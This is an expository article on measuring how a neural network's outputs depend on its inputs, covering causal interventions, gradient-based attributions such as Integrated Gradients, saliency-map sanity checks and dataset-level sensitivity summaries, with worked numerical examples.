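# Sensitivity, causal indices and average causal effects: measuring how a neural network's outputs depend on its inputs

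## The network, its inputs and the question being asked

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes a list of input numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph or the entries on a loan form, passes them through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, and produces an output such as a probability or a price. Training changes the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. After training, the weights no longer change, so the same inputs always give the same output and the network is a fixed function, f(x1, …, xn).

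One could in principle write out the network's function in full, but with millions or billions of weights the formula would explain very little. Researchers have therefore developed input attribution methods, which give each input a number for its part in the output. Some methods measure how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. Others multiply the weights along each path through the network and add up the products. Still others compute the average output when an input is set to a chosen value, or divide the variation in the output among the inputs.

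The methods often disagree. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the inputs are ranked identically. They attribute many such conflicts to mathematical assumptions that differ between methods and that users rarely see. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) reach a similar view from statistics. They argue that "importance" covers several notions, and that it makes little sense to benchmark two methods against each other unless both are meant to measure the same one.

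A function doesn't specify which inputs it will receive. That information comes from the distribution of the inputs, which describes how often each combination of values occurs. A loan network can compute an output for any combination of age and length of employment, but no 20-year-old applicant has worked for 30 years. Some indices depend only on the function, while others also depend on the distribution and can change when the same network is used on a different population. By convention, X1 denotes an input as it varies over the distribution, and x1 denotes one particular value.

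### Slopes, averages and spread

The partial derivative of a function with respect to one input is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. For example, g(a, b) = a²·b equals 18 at a = 3, b = 2. Increasing a to 3.01 raises g to 18.1202, which is 12.02 units of output per unit of input. This ratio approaches 12 as the step shrinks, so the partial derivative ∂g/∂a is 12 at this point, though it can differ at other points.

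The expectation of a quantity Y, written E[Y], is its average over the distribution, with common values counting for more than rare ones. If Y can only be 0 or 1, its expectation equals the probability that it is 1. The variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the expectation, and its square root is the standard deviation. A standard normal variable follows a bell curve with expectation 0 and variance 1.

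The conditional expectation E[Y | X = x] is the average of Y over only the cases where X happens to equal x. It often differs from the average that would result from making X equal to x.

### Observing a value and setting it

Stained fingers help to predict lung cancer, because smoking both stains the fingers and causes the disease. Scrubbing the stains off would not lower anyone's risk, as *Epidemiology, genetic epidemiology and Mendelian randomisation* points out. To put numbers on the gap one needs a structural causal model, which is a list of assignments, one for each variable, that compute the variable from its direct causes and from outside noise. The machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) treats such a model as a short computer program and gives this one for an invented population:

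1. Toss a fair coin to decide whether a person exercises.
2. If the person exercises, set overweight to 0. Otherwise set it to 1 with probability 1/3.
3. If the person exercises, set heart disease to 0. Otherwise set it to 1 with probability 1/3, using a fresh draw.

Heart disease has probability 1/2 · 1/3 = 1/6 in the whole population. Suppose a doctor observes that somebody is overweight. That person cannot be an exerciser, so the risk is 1/3. Among people who are not overweight, three in five exercise, so the risk is 2/5 · 1/3 = 2/15.

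Suppose the doctor could make everyone overweight. In the program, this means replacing line 2 with "overweight := 1". The coin toss for exercise and the rule for heart disease stay the same, so the risk is 1/6. Replacing line 2 with "overweight := 0" also gives 1/6. Changing people's weight therefore has no effect on the risk, even though the observed risk differs by 1/5 between the two weight groups.

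Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, writes such a replacement as do(X = x). This operation replaces the equation that normally determines X with the constant x and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, so X no longer depends on its usual causes. The average of Y under this intervention is the interventional expectation, E[Y | do(X = x)]. In the example, it is 1/6 at overweight = 1, where the conditional expectation is 1/3.

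The two differ because exercise is a confounder, meaning a common cause of weight and heart disease. When data on the confounder exist, an analyst can often correct for it by computing the average within each of its groups and weighting each group by its share of the whole population. Among people who are not overweight, the risk is 1/3 without exercise and 0 with it. Half the population exercises, so the weighted average is 1/6, the same as under the intervention.

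The effect of an intervention depends on the direction of the arrows. In a variant from the same textbook, weight influences exercise. Some overweight people exercise because of their weight, and nobody else exercises. Nothing then influences both weight and heart disease, so the risk is 1/6 whether overweight is observed or set by intervention. More generally, Pearl points out that a distribution alone does not determine how it would change under an intervention. Any causal conclusion from purely observational data relies on at least one causal assumption that those data cannot test, though a controlled experiment can.

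A trained network is an unusually easy case because anyone who has its program can inspect it, edit a line and run it again. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, treat a feedforward network (where signals run only from input towards output) as a structural causal model, in which each neuron's value is assigned as a function of the layer below. Substituting the hidden layers into one another gives the output as a direct function of the inputs. They define the average causal effect in this reduced model as an interventional expectation minus a reference value.

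The network does not include the equations that generate its inputs, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues have to assume that no input causes another, although inputs may share a hidden cause. This is plausible for images, since someone can paint over one patch of a picture without changing the neighbouring pixels, but it is often false for the entries on a form.

### A test function with one ignored input

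A small formula can stand in for a trained network and still be simple enough to work through by hand:

f(x1, x2, x3, x4) = x1·x2 + x3

The fourth input, X4, has no influence on the output, as happens in a network when every weight leading out of an input is zero. X1, X2 and X4 are independent standard normals. The third input is X3 := 0.8·X4 + 0.6·noise, where the noise is another independent standard normal. X3 has variance 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, so it is also standard normal, and its correlation with X4 is 0.8.

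X4 can be read as schooling and X3 as job grade, both in standard deviations from the average, and f as a credit score. The network never uses schooling, but schooling influences job grade in the world. The example is chosen to break the assumption of Chattopadhyay and colleagues that no input causes another, because indices that agree under that assumption can differ without it.

The data point for every calculation is u = (2, 0.5, 1, 1).

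| Input | Where its values come from | Value at u | Part in f |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | standard normal, independent of the rest | 2 | multiplies x2 |
| x2 | standard normal, independent of the rest | 0.5 | multiplies x1 |
| x3 (job grade) | 0.8·X4 + 0.6·noise | 1 | added on |
| x4 (schooling) | standard normal, influences X3 | 1 | none |

The output at u is f = 2·0.5 + 1 = 2. Over the whole distribution, the output has mean 0 and variance 2, so the output at u is about 1.4 standard deviations above average. The product x1·x2 and the term x3 each contribute 1 to the variance. The noise in this person's job grade must have been 1/3, because 0.8·1 + 0.6·(1/3) = 1.

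### The choices that separate the indices

An index may describe one data point or a whole dataset. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) covers 26 existing methods in a single framework and finds that they differ in this choice, among other things, such as how they remove an input. In the test function, the choice matters most for x1. At u, where x2 is positive, raising x1 raises the output, but for half of the population x2 is negative and raising x1 lowers it. A plain average over the dataset lets these opposite effects cancel. For whole datasets, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, distinguish how much the network's output varies with an input from how much the input improves the network's accuracy, which can't be computed without the true outcomes.

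The measured effect also depends on the size of the change. For g = a²·b the slope at a = 3 was 12, but moving a from 3 to 4 raises g by 14. Chattopadhyay and colleagues define the individual causal effect as the change in the output for one data point when somebody sets one input to another value. Dividing this effect by the size of the step and letting the step shrink towards zero gives the partial derivative, provided the inputs do not cause one another. A slope can miss the effect of a larger change. If a network's output jumps from 0 to 1 when income passes a threshold, the slope is zero for everyone who is not exactly at the threshold, even though a large enough change in income could change their output. Raskutti and colleagues therefore treat "no effect at this point", "no effect near this point" and "no effect anywhere" as separate claims.

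A finite change also has to be measured from a baseline, which is a reference value or reference input. Sarpong and Commey list the usual choices: a vector of zeros, the population mean, a sample from the training data, or something made for the purpose, such as a blurred copy of an image. None of these is neutral, since a job grade of 1 is an advantage relative to zero but a shortfall relative to a colleague's grade of 2.

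The choice of values for the other inputs is the least visible and probably the most consequential. For a single data point, the analyst can leave them at their own values. For an average, Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish three ways of filling them in: with fixed baseline values, with draws from their ordinary joint distribution, or with draws from their conditional distribution given the input under study. If x4 is set high, ordinary draws pair long schooling with average job grades, a combination that is rare in the data, whereas conditional draws give higher job grades.

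Ordinary and conditional draws give the same average when the inputs are independent but different averages when they are correlated, and researchers dispute which is right. For a linear function of two correlated normal inputs, Fumagalli and colleagues show that conditional averaging adds a term to one input's effect that comes from the other input's coefficient.

A causal model of the inputs gives another answer, in which the remaining inputs respond as they would in the world. If schooling influences job grade but not the reverse, raising a person's schooling also raises their grade, while promoting them leaves their schooling unchanged. Someone who merely observed the higher grade would still be right to guess at more schooling, because a correlation of 0.8 between the two is the same in both directions.

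Finally, the claim may concern the network's output or an outcome in the world. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish the two by giving each feature two variables, one for the true property of the person and one for the number that enters the algorithm. Normally these are equal. Intervening on the number alone does not change the person, and its effect on the output can be computed without knowing how the true properties influence each other. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) warns that even a correct account of causes inside a model can be wrong as an account of causes outside it.

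A claim about the world can be about prediction or about cause. *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether a feature helps to predict an outcome from whether manipulating the feature would change it. A consequence of the outcome can predict it very well, even though manipulating that consequence would not change the outcome. Conversely, a cause that works entirely through another measured variable can seem unimportant in a predictive model that already includes that variable, although intervening on the cause would have a large effect.

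In the test function, for example, changing only schooling (x4) does not change the score, so x4 is irrelevant to the network's computation. Yet someone who knew only a person's schooling could predict the score better than chance, because schooling is associated with job grade. Once the job grade is known, schooling adds nothing to the prediction. If the person had really had more schooling, their job grade would have been higher, and so would their score. That does not tell us whether they would have been more likely to repay a loan, because the score is only a prediction of repayment and the model has no equation for repayment itself.

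## Sensitivity at one data point: the partial derivative

The sensitivity of a network to one input is the partial derivative of the output with respect to that input at a given data point. For a network with one hidden layer, this derivative has an exact formula. Each hidden unit j forms a weighted sum of the inputs, zj = bj + Σi wji·xi, and applies a nonlinear function σ to get its value, hj = σ(zj). The output is a weighted sum of these values, f = c + Σj vj·hj.

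Suppose somebody raises xi by a tiny amount ε. The sum zj then rises by wji·ε. The value hj rises by that amount times σ′(zj), the slope of σ at zj, and the output rises by vj times the change in hj. Adding up over the hidden units and dividing by ε gives

∂f/∂xi = Σj vj · σ′(zj) · wji

This is the chain rule, which multiplies the slopes along each route through the network and adds the products across routes. A common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, relu(z) = max(z, 0). Its slope is 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z, so units with negative z add nothing to the sum.

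Let f = 3·relu(x1 + 2·x2) + 5·relu(x1 − 3·x2). At the point (1, 1), the inputs to the two relus are 3 and −2, so the first relu has slope 1 and the second has slope 0. The partial derivative of f is therefore 3·1·1 + 5·0·1 = 3 with respect to x1 and 3·1·2 + 5·0·(−3) = 6 with respect to x2.

The factor vj·σ′(zj) is the same for every input, so backpropagation, the algorithm that also computes the gradients for training, calculates it only once. It runs the network forwards and stores the sums, then works back from the output. In the example, it turns the output weights (3, 5) into (3, 0) and multiplies these by the input weights to get (3, 6). In a deeper network, it repeats this step at each layer. A single backward pass gives the derivatives with respect to all the inputs.

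The alternative is to change the inputs slightly, one at a time. In *Neural Nets Tell Why*, a 1991 article for programmers, Klimasauskas runs the network once with a small amount added to an input and once with the same amount subtracted, then divides the difference in output by the total change in input. For a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, this would take 6,144 runs.

For the test function f = x1·x2 + x3, the partial derivatives with respect to x1, x2, x3 and x4 are x2, x1, 1 and 0. At u = (2, 0.5, 1, 1) they equal (0.5, 2, 1, 0). These values apply only at u, and averaging the derivatives over a dataset gives a different index. The derivatives at u predict the effect of small changes well. If x1 and x2 each rise by 0.01, the predicted output is 2.025 and the actual output is 2.0251. If both rise by 1, the predicted output is 4.5 but the actual output is 5.5, because the prediction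 omits the product of the two changes.

### Units, flat regions and the wrong question

A slope is the change in output per unit of input, so it depends on the unit. Suppose a network's predicted house price rises by 500 for each extra metre of street frontage. If somebody enters the frontage in millimetres and divides the matching weights by 1,000, every prediction stays the same, but the derivative falls to 0.5. Changing units can therefore change how inputs rank by slope. This matters a great deal when the inputs mix years, euros and counts, but little for pixels, which share one scale. Dividing each input by its standard deviation makes the slopes comparable, but they then depend on the population used to calculate the standard deviations.

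Klimasauskas changes inputs by a percentage instead. In an invented example, a credit network gives an applicant a score of 0.30, and the applicant needs 0.50. Raising income by 10% gives 0.60 and lowering it by 10% gives 0.15, while owning a home instead of renting gives only 0.31. The rise in income has twice the effect of the fall, so a single slope may not describe changes of ordinary size. Klimasauskas recommends varying the raw data, because preprocessing may turn the same 10% into a larger or smaller change at the network's input.

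A more serious problem arises where the function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − relu(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the derivative is 0, although moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Researchers call this saturation. Klimasauskas observed this in a small trained network whose output changed with an input mainly near the borders between classes, and suggested enlarging the nudge until the output changes noticeably.

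Whether the slope is zero can also depend on the other inputs. In the test function, ∂f/∂x2 is 0 wherever x1 = 0, but x2 affects the output when x1 is not zero. A zero derivative is therefore the weakest of the three claims of "no effect" that Raskutti and colleagues distinguish.

Even a correct non-zero slope describes how a small change in an input would affect the output, not what produced the output. At u, the slope for x2 is four times the slope for x1, yet setting either input to zero removes the whole product and lowers the output by 1. The slope for x2 is large only because x1 is large.

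### Multiplying by the input

In a linear model, an input's contribution is its coefficient times its value. Input times gradient applies the same rule to a network and scores each input xi·∂f/∂xi. At u this gives (2·0.5, 0.5·2, 1·1, 1·0) = (1, 1, 1, 0), so x1 and x2 now receive equal scores. Converting metres to millimetres no longer changes the score, because it multiplies the value by 1,000 and divides the slope by 1,000.

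However, the scores add up to 3, while the output is 2. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) explain the method as a linear approximation to f(x) − f(0), the difference between the output at x and the output at an all-zero input. The approximation is exact for a linear function, but for the product x1·x2 it counts the same 1 twice, once for each factor. The method also doesn't fix saturation, since the score in the flat example is 2·0 = 0.

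The implicit comparison with zero also causes problems. An input whose value is zero always gets a zero score, however the network uses it. That may suit a black background in an image, but the zero point of a temperature depends on the scale. A reading of 20 °C is also 293 kelvin, so with a slope of 0.1 per degree it scores 2 on one scale and 29.3 on the other. *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, by Kindermans and colleagues, examined such shifts. As *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) summarises the result, some methods change their scores when a constant shift of the input leaves the network's output unchanged. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes the shift as a separate test. The plain derivative passes it, because adding a constant to an input does not change any slope.

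### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with double counting and saturation together by averaging the slope over a whole path. The user chooses a baseline x′, and the method moves in a straight line from x′ to the actual input x. The score of input i is

IGi(x) = (xi − x′i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α·(x − x′)) dα

The integral is the average slope for input i along the line, and the factor in front is how far the input moves. In the flat example, the slope is 1 between 0 and 1 and is 0 between 1 and 2, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance gives 2·0.5 = 1, the full rise in the output.

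For the test function with a baseline of zeros, the line consists of the points (2α, 0.5α, α, α):

- For x1, the slope is x2 = 0.5α. Its average is 0.25, and 2·0.25 = 0.5.
- For x2, the slope is x1 = 2α. Its average is 1, and 0.5·1 = 0.5.
- For x3, the slope is always 1, so the score is 1.
- For x4, the slope is always 0, so the score is 0.

The scores (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) sum to 2, which equals f(u) because f is 0 at the baseline. For a real network, a program replaces the integral with an average over m points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually come within 5% of the integral, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. With 20 points, their formula gives a total of 2.05 at u. A simple way to check whether m is large enough is to compare the total with f(x) − f(x′).

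They justify the method by axioms, which are properties they think any attribution should have:

- Completeness: the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- Sensitivity(a), which is not the partial derivative despite its name: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score. Completeness implies this.
- Sensitivity(b), or "dummy": an input that the function ignores gets a score of zero.
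- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.
- Linearity: the scores for a·f1 + b·f2 are a times the scores for f1 plus b times the scores for f2.
- Symmetry: if swapping two inputs never changes the function, and the two have equal values at the input and equal values at the baseline, they get equal scores.

The plain gradient violates Sensitivity(a), as the flat example shows. Implementation invariance rules out DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Like gradient computation, these methods pass scores back from the output layer by layer, but they replace slopes with finite differences or shares, for which the chain rule does not hold in general. Sundararajan and colleagues compare relu(relu(x1) − 1 − relu(x2)) with relu(relu(x1 − 1) − relu(x2)), which always give the same output. DeepLIFT and LRP score the inputs of the two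 formulas differently, while Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both at the point (3, 1) with a baseline of zeros. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) justifies requiring implementation invariance on the grounds that the scores may otherwise carry information about the architecture.

The axioms do not single out one method. Paths other than the straight line from the baseline to the input satisfy all of them except symmetry. On the test function, a path that raises x1 to 2 before changing x2 from zero gives (0, 1, 1, 0), and the reverse order gives (1, 0, 1, 0). Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always preserves symmetry. Averages over several paths can also preserve it, including the Shapley value, which averages over every order of changing the inputs. For min(x1, x2) at (1,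 3) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to x1, and the Shapley value attributes half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. Chattopadhyay and colleagues argue that the values of the other inputs bias the scores, because those inputs also change along the path.

### Choosing the baseline

The same person can get very different scores from different baselines. Suppose the baseline is a person with inputs (1, 1, 0, 0) and therefore an output of 1. Along the line to u, x1 rises from 1 to 2 while x2 falls from 1 to 0.5. The Integrated Gradients scores are now (0.75, −0.75, 1, 0), so the score of x2 is now negative, and the scores sum to the difference of 1 between the two outputs.

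| Method at u | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial derivative | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | no meaning |
| Input times gradient | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients from (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0.75 | −0.75 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and carries no signal, such as a black image. The second condition matters because someone can alter a picture of a microscope very slightly so that the network's score for "elephant" is zero. If that picture were the baseline, the attributions would partly reflect the microscope. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark for networks that take molecules as input, follows this advice by confirming that all its test networks predict "no pattern" for an all-zero input.

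Sometimes the question determines the baseline. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) uses the inputs of an earlier forecast as the baseline, so the scores divide the change in the forecast among the inputs. I think this kind of baseline is the easiest to defend, but many problems don't have one. Higgs and colleagues point out that a weather model has no obvious "null" state. The average state may never occur, and even a line between two real states can pass through impossible ones.

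Changing the input's units doesn't change the scores, as long as the baseline is converted in the same way and the model is adjusted to match. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists this as a further axiom, affine scale invariance, which covers both stretching and shifting the input and baseline together.

### Saliency maps and the randomisation tests

Gradient attribution became popular through its use on images. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) trained an image network on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. For a given photograph, they computed the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel's three colour values and displayed the largest of the three magnitudes as that pixel's brightness. The brightest pixels in this saliency map are those where a small change would affect the score most.

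Simonyan and colleagues tested whether the maps could locate objects. A segmentation program took the most salient 5% of pixels as examples of the object's colours and the least salient 30% as examples of the background, then drew a box around the resulting region. This method had an error rate of 46.4% in a 2013 competition. The winner's error rate was 29.9%, but the winner had trained on object locations, whereas Simonyan and colleagues had used only class labels. The result shows that large derivatives tend to fall on or near the object, but it is weaker evidence about what the network relied on, because a network may also use the surroundings, such as the leaf under a butterfly.

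In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a weaker requirement, that a map explaining a trained network should at least depend on what the network learned. In one test they replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down until the whole network was random, and compared the maps before and after. They also randomised each layer separately, leaving the others as trained. In another test they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. The networks ranged from small ones for handwritten digits and clothing to Inception v3, a large photograph classifier.

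The maps from the plain gradient changed substantially, as did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during backpropagation, gave almost the same map for a trained network and a random one. Its sharp outlines resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network, though a person could have mistaken them for an explanation.

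Integrated Gradients and input times gradient gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. With signs included, the rank correlation with the original scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but this change was not visible in the images. Adebayo and colleagues attribute the outline to the multiplication by the input, because a picture multiplied by random numbers still looks like the picture, especially if most of it is black.

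Later work made the test results less conclusive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built tasks with several objects in each image, only one of which determined the label. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed on these tasks, so the outcome depends on the task as well as the method. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) randomised all the weights of an Earth-system model at once, with five random seeds, and found that Integrated Gradients and input times gradient did fairly well. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) still uses the test, but as a complementary check with known shortcomings. Failing the test is still informative, but passing it shows only that the scores depend on the weights, which can also be true of meaningless scores.

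### Gradient attributions in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now apply the same formulas to language models, where they measure sensitivity to pieces of text and sometimes to components inside the network. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) repeats the old complaints that plain gradient maps are often noisy and poor at singling out the relevant inputs. One remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the maps of many slightly altered copies of the input. The effects of nudging pixels also remain hard to interpret. In *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, Miao and Matveev (2025) mapped the sensitivity of an image network block by block and found interesting patterns but drew few firm conclusions.

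Input times gradient is still attractive mainly because it takes little compute. A researcher can measure what a component does by replacing its activity with the activity from a contrasting prompt and rerunning the model, but this takes one run per component. Input times gradient estimates all these effects from one backward pass by multiplying each difference in activity by the slope. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) warn in *Matryoshka attribution* that the estimates can miss components that matter causally. Their own method learns a ranking of components from trial interventions. On a public benchmark, it beat both input times gradient and Integrated Gradients at finding components that preserve the model's behaviour. On a measure that rewards very small sets of components, it sometimes beat Integrated Gradients and sometimes did slightly worse.

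The estimates become less accurate as the change gets larger. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared gradient scores with the effects of real interventions on features that a separate tool had extracted from a model's internal activity. For small changes, the two agreed closely. For changes scaled to the largest activity observed in each feature, the scores still nearly always had the right sign. At five times that size, the real effect usually differed from the score by more than half.

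Integrated Gradients does not remove this limit, because it measures how the output changes between the baseline and the input, not how it responds to small changes around the input. Arora and colleagues cite a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues that any complete and linear method may do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model responds to local changes. For example, with one input at x = 2 and a baseline of 0, completeness forces the score to equal f(2) − f(0). This is 1 for the saturated function above, for f(x) = x/2, and for a function that climbs from 0 to 2 at x = 1 and then falls back to 1 at x = 2. Yet a small increase at x = 2 leaves the first output unchanged, raises the second and lowers the third.

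Higgs and colleagues compared gradient scores with known answers. They trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a standard three-equation model of chaos, and computed the true derivatives from the equations. They put these into the formulas for the plain derivative, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients to get a separate reference for each method. The network's scores mostly resembled the reference computed with the same formula, and the signed scores from plain derivatives and from input times gradient were almost uncorrelated with each other. Higgs and colleagues conclude that the methods answer different questions and do not approximate one true explanation. The network's forecasts were nearly perfect, with an R² of 0.9999, but its derivatives could be furthest from the true ones where its forecasts were most accurate.

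## Sensitivity summed up over a dataset

A network has a separate set of partial derivatives at each data point, so a dataset of 10,000 people yields 10,000 sensitivities for every input. Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2020), in *NeuralSens*, condense them into three summaries. If s1, …, sN are the derivatives of the output with respect to one input at the N data points, the summaries are:

- the mean, m = (s1 + … + sN)/N
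- the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average of (sk − m)²
- the root mean square, which is the square root of the average of sk²

The squared root mean square equals the squared mean plus the squared standard deviation. A high root mean square can therefore come from a steep, steady slope or from one that varies a lot.

X1 and X2 are standard normal, so the test function's derivatives (x2, x1, 1 and 0) give:

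| Summary | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Root mean square | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The mean shows which way the output usually moves when the input rises. For x1 it is zero, because the positive and negative slopes cancel. Someone who looked only at the mean would discard x1 and x2, which together produce half of the output's variance. Slopes also cancel in real data. Pizarroso and colleagues trained a network to predict Madrid's daily electricity demand from the temperature and the type of day. The network's sensitivity to temperature was negative in winter, when warmer weather reduces heating, and positive in summer, when it increases cooling.

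A large standard deviation can mean either a curve or an interaction with another input. In the test function, the output is a straight line in x1 for each person, but the line's slope depends on that person's x2. Pizarroso and colleagues read a standard deviation near zero as a linear relationship and a larger one as a nonlinear relationship, but the second reading leaves out interactions.

The root mean square is the measure of importance because squaring prevents positive and negative slopes from cancelling. It still depends on the population. If X2 had mean 3 instead of 0, the root mean square for x1 would rise from 1 to √10, or about 3.2, with no change to the network. Correlation alone does not give an input a nonzero score, so schooling (x4) gets zero on all three summaries despite its correlation with job grade.

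### NeuralSens and other importance measures

NeuralSens is also the name of Pizarroso and colleagues' R package, which computes the derivatives of feedforward networks by the chain rule and plots the summaries. They first tried it on artificial data in which Y = X1² − 0.5·X2 plus a little noise, with a third input that does not affect Y. All inputs were standard normal, so a perfect network's derivatives would have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for X1, and a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0 for X2. A trained network with ten hidden units came close, although its derivatives for X2 at the first two data points were −0.45 and −0.35.

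For the irrelevant X3, the mean was −0.003 and the standard deviation was 0.030. Both are close to zero, but Pizarroso and colleagues had no rule for how small a standard deviation must be for a relationship to count as linear.

To check whether the summaries depend on the random starting weights, they also trained 50 networks from different starting weights at each of three sizes, with 1, 10 and 20 hidden units. Once a network had enough units to predict well, the summaries hardly varied. They conclude that networks with sufficiently precise predictions will have the same derivatives, but this doesn't follow. For example, adding 0.01·sin(100·x) to a function changes its output by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 1. Higgs and colleagues found large slope errors of this kind in their nearly perfect forecasting network.

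One comparison with other measures used a network trained on the iris dataset to identify three species from the length and width of their petals and sepals. Averaged over the three outputs, the root mean square sensitivity was 0.225 for petal length and 0.214 for petal width, compared with 0.035 for sepal length and 0.056 for sepal width. For the species setosa, the mean sensitivities resembled the scores from Olden's method and the root mean squares resembled those from Garson's, two older measures that add up products of weights. LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction at a time, supported the same relationships for three sample flowers but gave no score for the whole dataset.

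The iris results also show how a mean can mislead. For the species versicolor, the mean sensitivity to petal length was −0.099, which Pizarroso and colleagues interpret as shorter petals making versicolor more likely. But the standard deviation was 0.176. Versicolor petals are longer than those of setosa and shorter than those of virginica, so a longer petal should make versicolor more likely for a small flower and less likely for a large one.

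In another comparison, a network predicted nitric oxide pollution around Boston from three inputs. The root mean square sensitivity ranked access to highways as the most important input, which was hard to tell from plots of the output against each input. But Pizarroso and colleagues found one such plot, Lek's profile, more informative about the model than their own plot of sensitivities. Lek's profile varies one input while holding the others at a few typical combinations. NeuralSens took about as long to run as Lek's profile. Both were slower than adding up weights, but much faster than drawing a separate curve for every data point.

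### Alpha-curves: everywhere or only in a small region

Two inputs can have the same root mean square even if one matters a little for everyone and the other matters greatly for a few people. To tell such cases apart, Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2023), in *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks*, calculate a whole family of averages:

Mα = ((|s1|^α + … + |sN|^α)/N)^(1/α)

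At α = 1, Mα is the average absolute slope, and at α = 2 it is the root mean square slope. As α grows, the steepest slopes get more weight, and in the limit α = ∞, Mα equals the largest absolute slope in the dataset. Plotting Mα against α gives the input's alpha-curve, which never decreases as α increases.

Suppose input A has a slope of 1 for everyone, while input B has a slope of 5 for one person in 100 and 0 for the others. At α = 2, B's score is √(25/100) = 0.5. The table also includes the test function's input x1, which has a slope of x2.

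| Input | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: slope 1 for everyone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: slope 5 for 1 in 100 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.58 | 5 |
| x1 in the test function | 0.80 | 1 | 1.32 | largest \|x2\| in the data |

A ranks far above B at α = 1 and below it at α = 4. An analyst who removes inputs with a low average slope would remove B, which could be a serious mistake if the one person in 100 is the patient with a rare reaction. The right-hand end of the curve needs caution because it depends on a single data point. For x1, that end can only rise as more people are added to the dataset.

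Pizarroso and colleagues take a flat curve at zero to mean that the input is irrelevant, a flat curve above zero to mean that the relationship is linear, and a rising curve to mean that the slope varies. They acknowledge that a rising curve can come from either a nonlinear effect or an interaction. The curve for x1 rises only because x1 interacts with x2. A flat curve can also be ambiguous for relu networks, which fall outside their theory because it assumes a smooth function. The V-shaped function relu(x) + relu(−x) has a slope of −1 on one side and 1 on the other, so its alpha-curve is flat. The ordinary standard deviation of the slope would reveal the change of sign.

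Pizarroso and colleagues' main example is Y = X1² + 2·X2 + 0.1·∛X3, with 50,000 draws from standard normal inputs. X3 ranked well below X1 and X2 by root mean square, by SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and by permutation, which shuffles one input and measures the change in prediction error. But the alpha-curve of X3 climbed steeply for α above 4, because the cube root is extremely steep near zero. They conclude that changes in X3 near zero cause large changes in the output.

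A short calculation suggests otherwise, because the slope for X3 exceeds X2's slope of 2 only when X3 is within about 0.002 of zero, and crossing that range changes Y by less than 0.03. Even moving X3 from −1 to 1 changes Y by only 0.2, the same as a step of 0.1 in X2. A high peak in an alpha-curve shows that the slope is steep somewhere, but not that the steep region is wide enough to change the output much.

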